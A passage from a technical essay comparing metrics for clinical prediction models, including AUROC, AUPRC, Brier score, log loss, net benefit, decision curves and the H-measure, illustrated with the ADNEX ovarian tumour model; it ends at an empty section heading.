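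AUROC is semi-proper, meaning that no predictions score better on average than the true risks, but any distortion that preserves the order of those risks scores equally well. Its defenders can argue that this fault is easy to repair, because a model whose risks are all 100 times too low can be corrected by multiplying them by 100, while no such correction helps a model that ranks patients badly. That is a fair point for a hospital with enough outcome data to recalibrate the models it buys, but a hospital that will use a model as delivered has more reason to worry about whether the predicted risks are accurate.

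Some objections to AUROC have less force for rankings. Chicco and Jurman complain that the area includes a square where sensitivity and specificity are both below 50%, which accounts for 0.25 of the total. However, the square adds the same 0.25 to any model whose curve passes above it, as the curve of nearly every usable model does. It makes the values look better without changing the order. (A more serious objection, which Baygin and colleagues attribute to the statistician David Hand, is that AUROC hides an average over error costs that differ from model to model.)

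### The dispute over rare conditions

Many researchers believe that AUROC misleads when a condition is rare, and recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead. This curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. Researchers often estimate the area by average precision, which adds up the positive predictive value at each threshold, weighted by the gain in sensitivity there:

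average precision = Σ (gain in sensitivity at threshold t) × (positive predictive value at t)

A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the condition's prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.3 is poor for a condition that half the patients have and impressive for one that affects 1%.

The argument for AUPRC starts from a real problem with the false positive rate. The 2026 guide *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* notes that this rate divides false alarms by all the patients without the condition, so a large number of false alarms can still give a low rate. In one scenario from Baygin and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and the ROC curve is identical, but positive predictive value falls from 0.889 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.008 at 0.1%.

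This reasoning affects which models researchers choose. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selected the final classifier with the highest AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reported both AUROC, for comparison with earlier models, and average precision, to describe the patients ranked highest.

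McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for rare conditions. They proved that the two areas have nearly the same form. Set the threshold at the predicted risk of each patient with the condition in turn, and note the false positive rate (FPR) each time. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / proportion of patients flagged)

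AUPRC can rank models differently from AUROC because it divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the proportion of patients flagged. Prevalence doesn't affect the ranking, since it is the same for every model tested on the same patients. At high thresholds a model flags few patients, and dividing by that small proportion makes false alarms count for more. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to mistakes among the patients with the highest predicted risks, whether or not the condition is rare.

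For example, a model might rank ten patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, with the two who have the condition second and eighth. Swapping the first and second patients raises AUROC from 0.563 to 0.625, and so does swapping the seventh and eighth instead. The first swap raises average precision from 0.375 to 0.625, but the second raises it only to 0.393.

Which swap matters more depends on how doctors will use the predictions. In cancer screening the threshold is low and the main aim is to miss nobody, so the patient in eighth place matters most. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for screening and for models whose use is not yet known. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when a company picks a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

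Choosing models by AUPRC raises a fairness concern because groups with a higher prevalence tend to fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and improved a model step by step, choosing each time from 15 random reshufflings of the predictions. Choosing by AUROC improved discrimination in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences and showed a clearer tilt toward the higher-prevalence group where they differed more. The supporting proof applies only when the model is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group and the condition is extremely rare there.

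To trace how the belief had spread, they also searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of language models and found 424 that recommend AUPRC for rare conditions. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that prevalence describes the patients, and that how serious an error is depends on the decision being made, so a condition's rarity doesn't by itself determine how serious a false alarm is. They also object that AUPRC, like F1, doesn't directly credit true negatives. In their view, AUROC measures ranking and doesn't overestimate performance for rare conditions, and people who want to know about false alarms should look at a measure of clinical utility.

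Supporters of AUPRC are right that readers need to know how many alarms will be false. Positive predictive value at the threshold doctors will use measures this directly, unlike AUPRC, which averages over all thresholds. Even where only the top of the ranking matters, as with a fixed number of intensive care beds, the count that Flores and colleagues suggest is simpler than AUPRC.

### Scores for the probabilities themselves

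The remaining candidates score each predicted risk p against the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², is strictly proper, so it reflects damage to the predicted risks that AUROC misses. Based on the published average risks, dividing the ADNEX risks by 100 would raise the Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.48. Assigning every woman a 48.5% risk would give a score of 0.25.

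*The index of prediction accuracy* (Kattan and Gerds, 2018) compares three models that cannot rank patients. The first gives every patient the prevalence as their risk, the second gives each a random number between 0 and 1, and the third gives each either 0 or 1 at random. All three have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first would mislead nobody, while the third would steer patients towards or away from treatment with complete confidence. At a prevalence of 50%, their expected Brier scores are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50.

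A Brier score is hard to interpret because it depends heavily on the patients. By Hoessly's formula, a perfect prediction for a patient whose true risk is 10% still adds 0.09 to the expected score. Predicting 20% for that patient raises this by only 0.01, while replacing the patient with one whose true risk is 20%, and predicting it perfectly, raises it by 0.07. In Hoessly's simulations, a perfect model typically scored 0.168 in one population, while a model that overestimated risks by ten percentage points scored 0.064 in another, so a low score doesn't prove good calibration.

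The index of prediction accuracy, also known as the scaled Brier score, makes the number easier to interpret:

index = 1 − (Brier score of the model / Brier score of giving everyone the prevalence)

The index of prediction accuracy is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that does no better than the prevalence. Kattan and Gerds call models below 0 harmful. ADNEX has an index of 0.469, and the version with divided risks would have about −0.92. Kattan and Gerds's own model of which men with prostate cancer under surveillance would get worse within a year had a Brier score of 0.162. Giving every man the average risk scored 0.174, so the model's index was only about 0.07.

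The index's divisor is the same for every model on a shared dataset, so the index and the Brier score rank the models identically. The index is still unreliable across datasets because it also depends on prevalence, as Kattan and Gerds acknowledge. Even the order of two models can change from one population to another. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) stresses that a comparison of two prediction rules by Brier score holds for one target population, because prevalence and the mix of patients affect the result.

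Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the usual training objective for neural networks:

log loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Log loss, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. The main difference is that log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. For a model that assigns a 99% risk to a patient without the condition, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. The guide favors log loss where false confidence would be catastrophic. But Baygin and colleagues point out that log loss is infinite when a prediction of 0% or 100% turns out wrong. One such prediction among thousands would put a model last, so a ranking by log loss needs a rule for predictions of exactly 0% or 100%.

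### What recalibration does to each measure

The recalibrated ADNEX is a practical test of all these candidates. The classification measures in the table use the 10% threshold.

| Measure | Type | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Index of prediction accuracy | Strictly proper | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Log loss, sum over 894 women (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 370 | 337 |
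| AUROC | Semi-proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| AUPRC | Semi-proper | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | Improper | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| F1 | Improper | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | Improper | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance) | Improper | 0.592 | 0.392 |

Every strictly proper measure improved, and both ranking measures stayed the same. The improper classification measures got markedly worse, except the diagnostic odds ratio (TP × TN divided by FP × FN), which rose from 37.4 to 43.3. Someone choosing between the two versions by F1 or MCC would keep the one that underestimates risk.

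Log loss was bound to improve, because the correction minimises it on the same women. The fall in the classification measures is more informative. It comes from the extra women with benign tumours whose estimated risk moved above 10%. A 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A supporter of the MCC could say that more false alarms are a worse outcome, and that would be right if the two errors were equally bad. But a surgeon who believed that would have no reason to use a 10% threshold.

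One workaround is to use the threshold that gives each model its best MCC or F1. The measures are then semi-proper at best, like AUROC. But the threshold is now chosen to maximize a statistic, when it should depend on the harms of false positives and false negatives.

### Which candidates can rank models

The Brier score (or its scaled form) and log loss are the strongest candidates for a headline metric when models are tested on the same patients. AUROC can rank models by discrimination if calibration is checked separately. Accuracy, F1 and the MCC are poor choices at most clinical thresholds, and AUPRC suits fewer uses than its popularity suggests.

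Strict properness doesn't settle which of two wrong models is better, and in practice all models are somewhat wrong. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, one model version gave risks that were generally too high, and another gave risks that were too extreme. The extreme version had the better Brier score (0.190 against 0.200), but the other had the better log loss (0.583 against 0.605 per patient). A field that wanted one headline metric would still have to choose between the two scores. The Brier score is probably the safer choice for published rankings, because no single patient can decide the result.

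Neither score can show that a model is worth using, because neither takes account of the decision. The expected Brier score rises with the square of the error in the risk, whether or not the error would change anyone's treatment, which is the core of an objection by Assel and colleagues. In the same simulation, one version pushed risks below 10% towards zero and all other risks towards certainty. Its index of prediction accuracy was −1.10, which Kattan and Gerds would call harmful. But at the 10% threshold it put every patient on the same side as the correct model, so doctors who acted only on the classification would have treated everyone identically. (Patients who heard the numbers would have been badly misinformed.)

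A model can also score well without improving decisions. If ADNEX gave every woman at a specialist centre an accurate risk, and all the risks lay between 15% and 95%, its AUROC and index of prediction accuracy could both be excellent. But with a 10% threshold, every woman would have the advanced operation, just as she would if the surgeon performed it on everyone without using a model.

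## Net benefit and the clinical cost of errors

A score that reflects decisions has to put missed cancers and unnecessary operations on the same scale. The decision threshold already implies how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

### From a threshold to an exchange rate

Suppose an intervention brings a benefit B to a patient who has the condition and a cost C to a patient who doesn't. Both are measured against not intervening, so B includes the harm that a missed cancer would have done. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from intervening is

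p × B − (1 − p) × C

The threshold t is the risk at which this gain is zero. As Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) explain in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, it follows that

t / (1 − t) = C / B

At a threshold of 10%, the left side is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The harm of one unnecessary operation is then a ninth of the benefit of treating one cancer, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

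The same equation gives a threshold when someone can put a value on each outcome. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) does this for prostate biopsy, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome. A man without high-grade cancer scores 1 if he has no biopsy and 0.95 if he has an unnecessary one. A man with high-grade cancer scores 0.8 if the biopsy finds it and 0.35 if the cancer goes undetected. An unnecessary biopsy lowers the score by 0.05 and a necessary one raises it by 0.45, so the ratio of harm to benefit is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%.

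Evidence about treatment can also set the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Among 100 people with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk worth treating. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A better treatment therefore changes the weights in any score that uses the threshold, even if the model and the patients stay the same.

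### Calculating net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this exchange rate to score prediction models. With N patients, the formula is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At the 10% threshold, the transIOTA results are as follows.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443 |
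| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 434/894 − (460/894)/9 = 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A policy with a net benefit of 0.443 is as good as one that gives advanced surgery to 443 of every 1,000 women, all 443 of whom have a malignant tumour.

ADNEX has a net benefit 0.014 higher than surgery for everyone. It misses 20 cancers that surgery for everyone would treat, but it spares 296 women an unnecessary operation. One missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296, leaving a net 116 operations avoided, or about 130 per 1,000 women. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes the net benefit for the treated, which counts true positives, from the net benefit for the untreated, which counts true negatives. The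 two versions rank policies identically, and the second is easier to understand when the usual practice is to treat everyone.

Net benefit accounts for true negatives even though its formula has no term for them, so it does not share the fault that makes F1 unsuitable for deciding whether to operate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the weight given to a false positive already reflects how much worse it is than a true negative. If transIOTA had included another 1,000 women with benign tumours, all correctly classified, ADNEX's lead over operating on everyone would have grown from 0.014 to 0.065, because operating on everyone would have meant 1,000 more unnecessary operations.

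### Decision curves

Clinicians disagree about thresholds, so Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit against the threshold. To draw this decision curve, an analyst calculates net benefit at each threshold in a reasonable range, using the counts of true and false positives and the odds that match the threshold. Two more lines show the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give a hypothetical example of 100 men who might have a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Using the marker would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss three cancers.

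| Threshold | Net benefit of biopsy for everyone | Net benefit of biopsy if the marker is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The two curves cross at a threshold of about 11%, where missing three cancers is as bad as performing 25 unnecessary biopsies. The better policy therefore depends on the doctor's threshold. A doctor with a 5% threshold should biopsy everyone, while a doctor with a 20% threshold should use the marker.

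When one model's net benefit curve is higher than another's at every reasonable threshold, the choice is clear even if clinicians disagree about the threshold. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how bad each kind of error is. Deciding whether to use ADNEX at all is easy, because its net benefit in transIOTA was higher than that of both simple policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

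Net benefit can serve as a headline metric only once someone has fixed the threshold. Averaging it over a range of thresholds also gives one number, but someone must then decide how much each threshold counts. Some decisions have an agreed threshold. *Developing clinical prediction models* reports that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment when the QRISK3 calculator gives a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of at least 10%. *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* explains that NICE's guideline on suspected cancer uses a 3% threshold for referral, which implies accepting about 32 unnecessary referrals for each cancer. Researchers could compare models for either decision by their net benefit at the agreed threshold, without a decision curve.

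The threshold has to be chosen using information from outside the curve, because a dataset of predicted risks and outcomes contains no information about how much harm an unnecessary operation does. Kerr and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit. Net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so this method leads to low thresholds regardless of how the treatment affects patients.

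Using the wrong threshold can also reverse a ranking. In the prostate example, the four outcome values correspond to a threshold of 10%. At 25%, an older risk calculator has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone, but biopsying everyone still ranks higher in a full calculation with the four values.

### Where the Brier score gives a different ranking

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared the Brier score with net benefit in four hypothetical situations. They calculated the results from formulas and checked them on a million simulated patients. In the main example, 20% of patients have a condition that is fatal if missed but easy to treat, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. The risk threshold for treatment should therefore be low, for example 5%, which implies that a missed case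 is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

| Test, policy or model | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Specific test (sensitivity 50%, specificity 95%) | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test (sensitivity 95%, specificity 50%) | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Model with correct risks | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
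| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.042 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.041 |

Of the two tests, the sensitive one is the obvious choice for a deadly and treatable condition. It has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold, but its Brier score is almost three times as high, and lower scores are better. These Brier scores treat a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative result as 0%. Using each test's predictive values instead narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better (0.117 against 0.139). The Brier score can also wrongly favor the more sensitive test. When 70% of patients have the condition and unnecessary treatment is very harmful, the more sensitive of two tests has the better Brier score (0.109 against 0.121), but the more specific one has the higher net benefit at an 80% threshold (0.44 against 0.39).

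The second comparison is between treating everyone and treating no one. Treating everyone is reasonable when the treatment is mild and the condition is deadly. Its Brier score is four times that of treating no one (lower is better), but its net benefit at a 5% threshold is much higher.

The third comparison adds the model that overestimates risk. At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test has the highest net benefit, followed by the model and then the specific test, which does worse than treating everyone. The specific test has the best Brier score of the three.

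The last comparison is between a model that overestimates risk and one that underestimates it. Overestimating is safer when missing a case is the greater danger, and the model that overestimates has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. The model that underestimates has the better Brier score. AUROC cannot distinguish between the two tests, which both have an AUROC of 0.725, or among the models, which all have 0.75.

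The study's design favored net benefit. Assel and colleagues looked for situations in which they expected the Brier score to mislead, and they judged the rankings by the same clinical priorities that the 5% threshold reflects. They acknowledge that clinical judgement is "hardwired" into net benefit. At a 20% threshold the two tests have equal net benefit, and at higher thresholds the specific test is better, as its Brier score suggests.

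The Brier score is not a good measure of general clinical value because it can fail in ordinary situations. For a test that gives only positive or negative results, it equals the proportion of patients the test classifies wrongly. Ranking tests by that proportion is the same as ranking them by net benefit at a 50% threshold, where both kinds of error count equally. People who prefer the Brier score or accuracy because they want to avoid a subjective threshold are therefore using a 50% threshold for these tests, which rarely suits medicine.

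Assel and colleagues still use the Brier score, for example to compare versions of a model early in development, but they object to using it to decide which model should guide treatment. They did not test versions of the score that weight the two kinds of error differently.

### One threshold for different patients

Net benefit assumes that treatment has the same expected benefit for every patient with the condition and the same expected harm for every patient without it. Kerr and colleagues question this assumption because surgery may be riskier for older patients, who would then have a higher risk threshold for treatment.

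Vickers and colleagues had argued earlier in 2016 that a range of thresholds captures differences in patients' preferences, so those preferences do not affect the choice of model if one model is best across the whole range. Kerr and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two groups of patients, one with a 40% threshold and one with a 60% threshold. In the population as a whole, model I has a slightly higher net benefit than model II at both thresholds (0.202 against 0.196 at 40%, and 0.140 against 0.134 at 60%). Model I performs equally well in both groups, but model II has a net benefit of 0.143 in the first and 0.191 in the second. Model I is clearly better for the first group and model II for the second, although the curves for the whole population make model I look marginally better for everyone.

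The problem arises because the groups differ in both predicted risk and threshold, which is probably common. ADNEX, for example, uses age to predict risk, and age also affects how well a woman recovers from an operation. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate decision curve for each group with its own threshold, which would mean several headline results instead of one. They say decision curves would be of no use for individual choices if every patient had a personal threshold.

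### Wrong risks that lead to the same decisions

Net benefit is semi-proper, so a model with wrong risks ties with a correct one if it puts every patient on the correct side of the threshold. If ADNEX gave an 11% risk to every woman it now places above the 10% threshold and 9% to all the others, its net benefit at 10% would still be 0.443. The tie is fair for a surgeon who only needs to decide whether to operate at a 10% threshold. But a surgeon with a 20% threshold would operate on no one, and a woman who almost certainly had cancer would be told that her risk was 11%. The single value at 10% would not reveal this fault, but a decision curve would, because net benefit would be zero at every threshold above 11%.

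Inaccurate risk estimates lower net benefit when they put patients on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. If a model's estimates are double the true risks and the threshold is 6%, doctors will treat patients whose true risk is between 3% and 6%, for whom treatment does more harm than good on average. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (2023) describes two real models for prostate biopsy with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUROC had poorer calibration, so the usual statistics did not show which to use. The decision curve showed that neither was better than doing a biopsy on every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold was above 30%, which few men would accept.

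Hospitals can sometimes correct such errors by moving the cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues describe a related measure, expected cost. The analyst assigns a cost to each type of error, then finds the cut-off with the lowest total. If a missed cancer is weighted nine times as heavily as an unnecessary operation, ADNEX's expected cost per woman is about 0.38 at a cut-off of 10% and falls to its minimum, 0.35, at 6%. The lower cut-off compensates for the model's tendency to underestimate risk. Expected cost therefore suits a hospital that can adjust the cut-off using its own data, while net benefit at the agreed threshold suits one that will use the model as delivered.

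### Comparing places with different prevalence

A perfect model finds every case and raises no false alarms, so its net benefit equals the prevalence, which is the highest value possible. Some researchers divide net benefit by the prevalence to get standardised net benefit, which has a maximum of 1. It is the share of cases that a policy with the same net benefit would treat if it treated nobody without the condition. Kerr and colleagues find it slightly easier to interpret than net benefit.

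ADNEX shows how much the choice can matter. The table applies a 10% threshold to transIOTA and to the UK study of premenopausal women.

| | transIOTA | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 48.5% | 7.5% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.041 |
| Standardised net benefit | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Best simple policy | Surgery for everyone (0.428) | Surgery for no one (0) |
| Lead over the best simple policy | 0.014 | 0.041 |

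ADNEX looks about ten times as useful in transIOTA by net benefit, and less than twice as useful by the standardised version. But its lead over the best simple policy is almost three times as large in the UK study. The best simple policy changes because treating everyone is better than treating no one only when the threshold is below the prevalence. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined cancer differently.)

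Standardised net benefit divides net benefit by prevalence, and its supporters want to compare a model's results across places with different prevalence. According to Van Calster and colleagues, decision scientists object that prevalence is an important part of clinical utility, since a model can help more people where more people have the condition. The dispute doesn't affect a ranking of models on the same patients, because standardising divides every score by the same prevalence.

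### Limited capacity

The standard net benefit formula assumes that every patient above the threshold gets the intervention, but intensive care units often have fewer beds than eligible patients. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit a hospital can achieve under such limits the realised net benefit. In one of their case studies, only three intensive care beds are free, which reduces the value of a hypothetical admission model. In another version, the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, which recovers some of the lost benefit but carries a higher penalty for false positives. The best allocation of beds changes once the calculation includes the limit.

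A shortage of intensive care beds can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the threshold is 20%, so that four false positives cancel out one true positive, and each model flags ten patients out of 100. Six of the patients flagged by the first model need intensive care, compared with five of those flagged by the second, so the first model has the higher net benefit (0.050 against 0.038). If there are only three beds and they go to the patients with the highest predicted risks, the second model has the higher net benefit if all of its top three need a bed and only two of the first model's do (0.030 against 0.018). A national ranking by net benefit can't reflect how many beds each hospital has.

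### How large a difference matters

In classical decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, however small the difference. But the formula for net benefit leaves out the extra tests or staff time a model may need. One way to include them is the test trade-off, which is 1 divided by the gain in net benefit. It gives the number of patients who must have the test for each additional net true positive.

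ADNEX's net benefit is 0.014 higher than that of surgery for everyone, a test trade-off of about 69 women per additional net true positive. Whether using ADNEX is worthwhile at that rate depends mainly on the burden of the blood test and the detailed ultrasound measurements. Recalibrating ADNEX raised its net benefit by only 0.0015, or one net true positive per 670 women, but the small gain may be worth having because recalibration requires nothing more from the patients.

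In *Urine NGAL as a biomarker for septic AKI*, adding a urine test to a clinical model for kidney injury raised net benefit by 0.025 at a 30% threshold, which means testing about 40 patients for each additional case detected, after accounting for false positives. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.002 to 0.046, so the true number of tests could be between about 22 and 500. A hospital might well pay for 22 tests per additional case but not for 500.

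Another approach is to subtract the harm of testing from net benefit at the start. Vickers and colleagues (2016) give the example of a model that needs an MRI scan. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one high-grade cancer, even with a perfect test, the deduction is 1/30, or 0.033. In transIOTA, a deduction that large would exceed ADNEX's lead in net benefit over operating on everyone.

Small gains are easy to overstate because the same gain can be reported in two units. *Precision cardiovascular risk prediction in type 1 diabetes* cites an earlier analysis in which extra patient information led, at a 10% threshold, to four more correct interventions and 37 fewer unnecessary ones per 10,000 people. The ratio of these numbers is close to the nine to one that the threshold implies, so they probably describe the same gain, and adding them would count it twice.

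Researchers in some fields rarely calculate net benefit. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models still rarely include decision curves. Where researchers have drawn them, as in a comparison on a large national database, the models had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

Vickers and colleagues argue in their 2019 guide that statistical significance matters little when choosing between options. Someone hurrying home should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35, even if the difference could be due to chance. This is good advice for a hospital that must choose a model now and can adopt either one equally easily. It applies less well when a hospital already has a working model, because switching takes time and money. A published ranking that ignored uncertainty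 could also prompt many hospitals to switch for a lead that disappears in the next study.

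## One score for a range of costs and prevalences

Net benefit needs one agreed threshold, but clinicians' thresholds for ovarian surgery range from 5% to 40%, and prevalence also differs between hospitals. One way to get a single score is to calculate the harm from a model's errors at each combination of threshold and prevalence, then take a weighted average. The Brier score, log loss and AUROC all do this, but their weights rarely suit a medical decision.

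### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

At a 10% threshold, a missed cancer can have a cost of 0.9 and an unnecessary operation a cost of 0.1, which keeps the nine-to-one ratio. At any threshold t, the costs are 1 − t and t, and the cost-weighted error per patient is

cost(t) = t × FP/N + (1 − t) × FN/N

For ADNEX at a threshold t of 10%, cost(t) is (0.1 × 164 + 0.9 × 20)/894, or 0.038. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) show in *Weighted Brier Score* that cost(t) equals (1 − t) × (prevalence − net benefit), so cost and net benefit rank models identically at any single threshold.

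Now suppose surgeons' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a woman has a predicted risk of 30%. If her tumour is benign, every surgeon with a threshold below 30% operates unnecessarily, at a cost equal to the threshold, and the rest make no error. The average cost is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. If her tumour is malignant, every surgeon with a threshold above 30% misses it, at a cost of one minus the threshold, and the average cost is 0.7²/2, or 0.245.

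Both results are half the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. The average cost over all thresholds is therefore half the Brier score. ADNEX's Brier score of 0.133 corresponds to an average cost of about 0.067 per woman. (Flores, Schiff and colleagues leave out the half when they state this result, although their own proof includes it. The constant makes no difference to a ranking.)

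The Brier score is one case of a general result, the Schervish representation, which takes its name from a 1989 paper by the statistician Mark Schervish. Any proper score that gives perfect predictions a penalty of zero has the form

score = ∫ cost(t) × w(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

The weight function w sets how much each threshold counts. The score is strictly proper if every part of the range has some weight. Net benefit at 10% puts all its weight on that threshold, so a model with wrong risk estimates can tie with a correct one. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold.

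The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Log loss weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as a 50% threshold. This weight grows without limit as t approaches 0% or 100%, which is why one confident mistake can make log loss infinite.

Neither pattern fits ovarian surgery. Half of the Brier score's weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if an unnecessary operation is worse than a missed cancer. Only 35% falls between 5% and 40%. The Brier score therefore averages in many decisions that no doctor would make, which explains the reversals that Assel and colleagues found.

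### What AUROC averages over

AUROC has no threshold in its formula, but it too is implicitly an average cost. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) derives the weights in that average.

Suppose that a model's risks are correct. Take the risk of one patient, A, as the threshold t, and pick another patient, B, at random. The cost at this threshold is t times the chance that B is a false positive, plus 1 − t times the chance that B is a false negative. Since the risks are correct, t is also the chance that A has the condition. The cost is therefore the chance that A has the condition while B doesn't and gets a higher risk, plus the chance that B has the condition while A doesn't and gets a higher risk. Either way, the model has put a pair of patients in the wrong order. Averaging over all choices of A gives

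average cost = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUROC)

With transIOTA's prevalence and an AUROC of 0.911, the average cost is 0.044. This average uses the risks the model assigned as its thresholds. If one model gives most women risks near 5% and another gives most women risks near 50%, their AUROCs depend mainly on different thresholds, and so on different assumptions about how bad a missed cancer is. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. In one of his examples, two models both have an AUROC of 0.75, but the case where both errors are equally bad gets about 70% of the weight for one model and none for the other.

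*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same average in terms of prevalence. When half the patients have the condition, Hand's formula gives an average cost of (1 − AUROC)/2. At a threshold t, the cost in this group is half the error rate that the same sensitivity and specificity would produce at a prevalence of 1 − t. The average error rate is therefore 1 − AUROC, so AUROC is the model's accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences. (The published theorem has an extra factor of ½, which cannot be right, because a perfect model has an accuracy of 1 at every prevalence and an AUROC of 1.) The prevalences included in the average again depend on the model's own predicted risks.

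Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one weight function for every model. It takes the weights from the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose two parameters set the position and width of the peak. The default, Beta(2,2), peaks at a threshold of 50% and falls to zero at both ends. The measure is then

H = 1 − (average cost of the model / average cost of a model that can't rank patients)

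The H-measure is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Hand compared two models that used different information to predict which bank customers would turn out to be good ones. The first had a lower AUROC than the second (0.567 against 0.591) but a higher H-measure (0.038 against 0.035).

Hand calls the choice of Beta(2,2) arbitrary. He recommends that researchers who know more about the costs use their own weights and also report the default so that others can compare results. When a missed case is the worse error, he suggests weights that peak at a threshold of 25%. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), by Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos, revised the default for data in which one outcome is much more common than the other. For low-threshold decisions, the original default is worse than the Brier score because it puts only 3% of its weight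 on thresholds below 10%, compared with 10% for the Brier score.

The H-measure also does not measure calibration. It assumes that users find the best cut-off for each cost ratio, whether or not the model's predicted risks match the actual risks. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the H-measure unchanged.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) challenge that assumption in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, arguing that people often fail to pick the best cut-off. They assume instead that the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen patient, and that costs vary uniformly and independently of it. The average loss then falls linearly as AUROC rises, with the same weights for every model. When half the patients have the condition, the loss is 1/4 for a perfect ranking, because a random cut-off is often not the best one, and 3/4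 for the worst possible ranking.

The reply makes AUROC consistent, but it assumes a clinic that sets its cut-off without considering the harm of errors. Surgeons who adopt a 10% threshold for ovarian tumours do consider that harm. Hand's criticism therefore holds when AUROC is used to summarise decisions, though neither side disputes that it measures ranking. Flach and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that Beta(2,2) is no less arbitrary than equal weights.

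### Weights that match the decision

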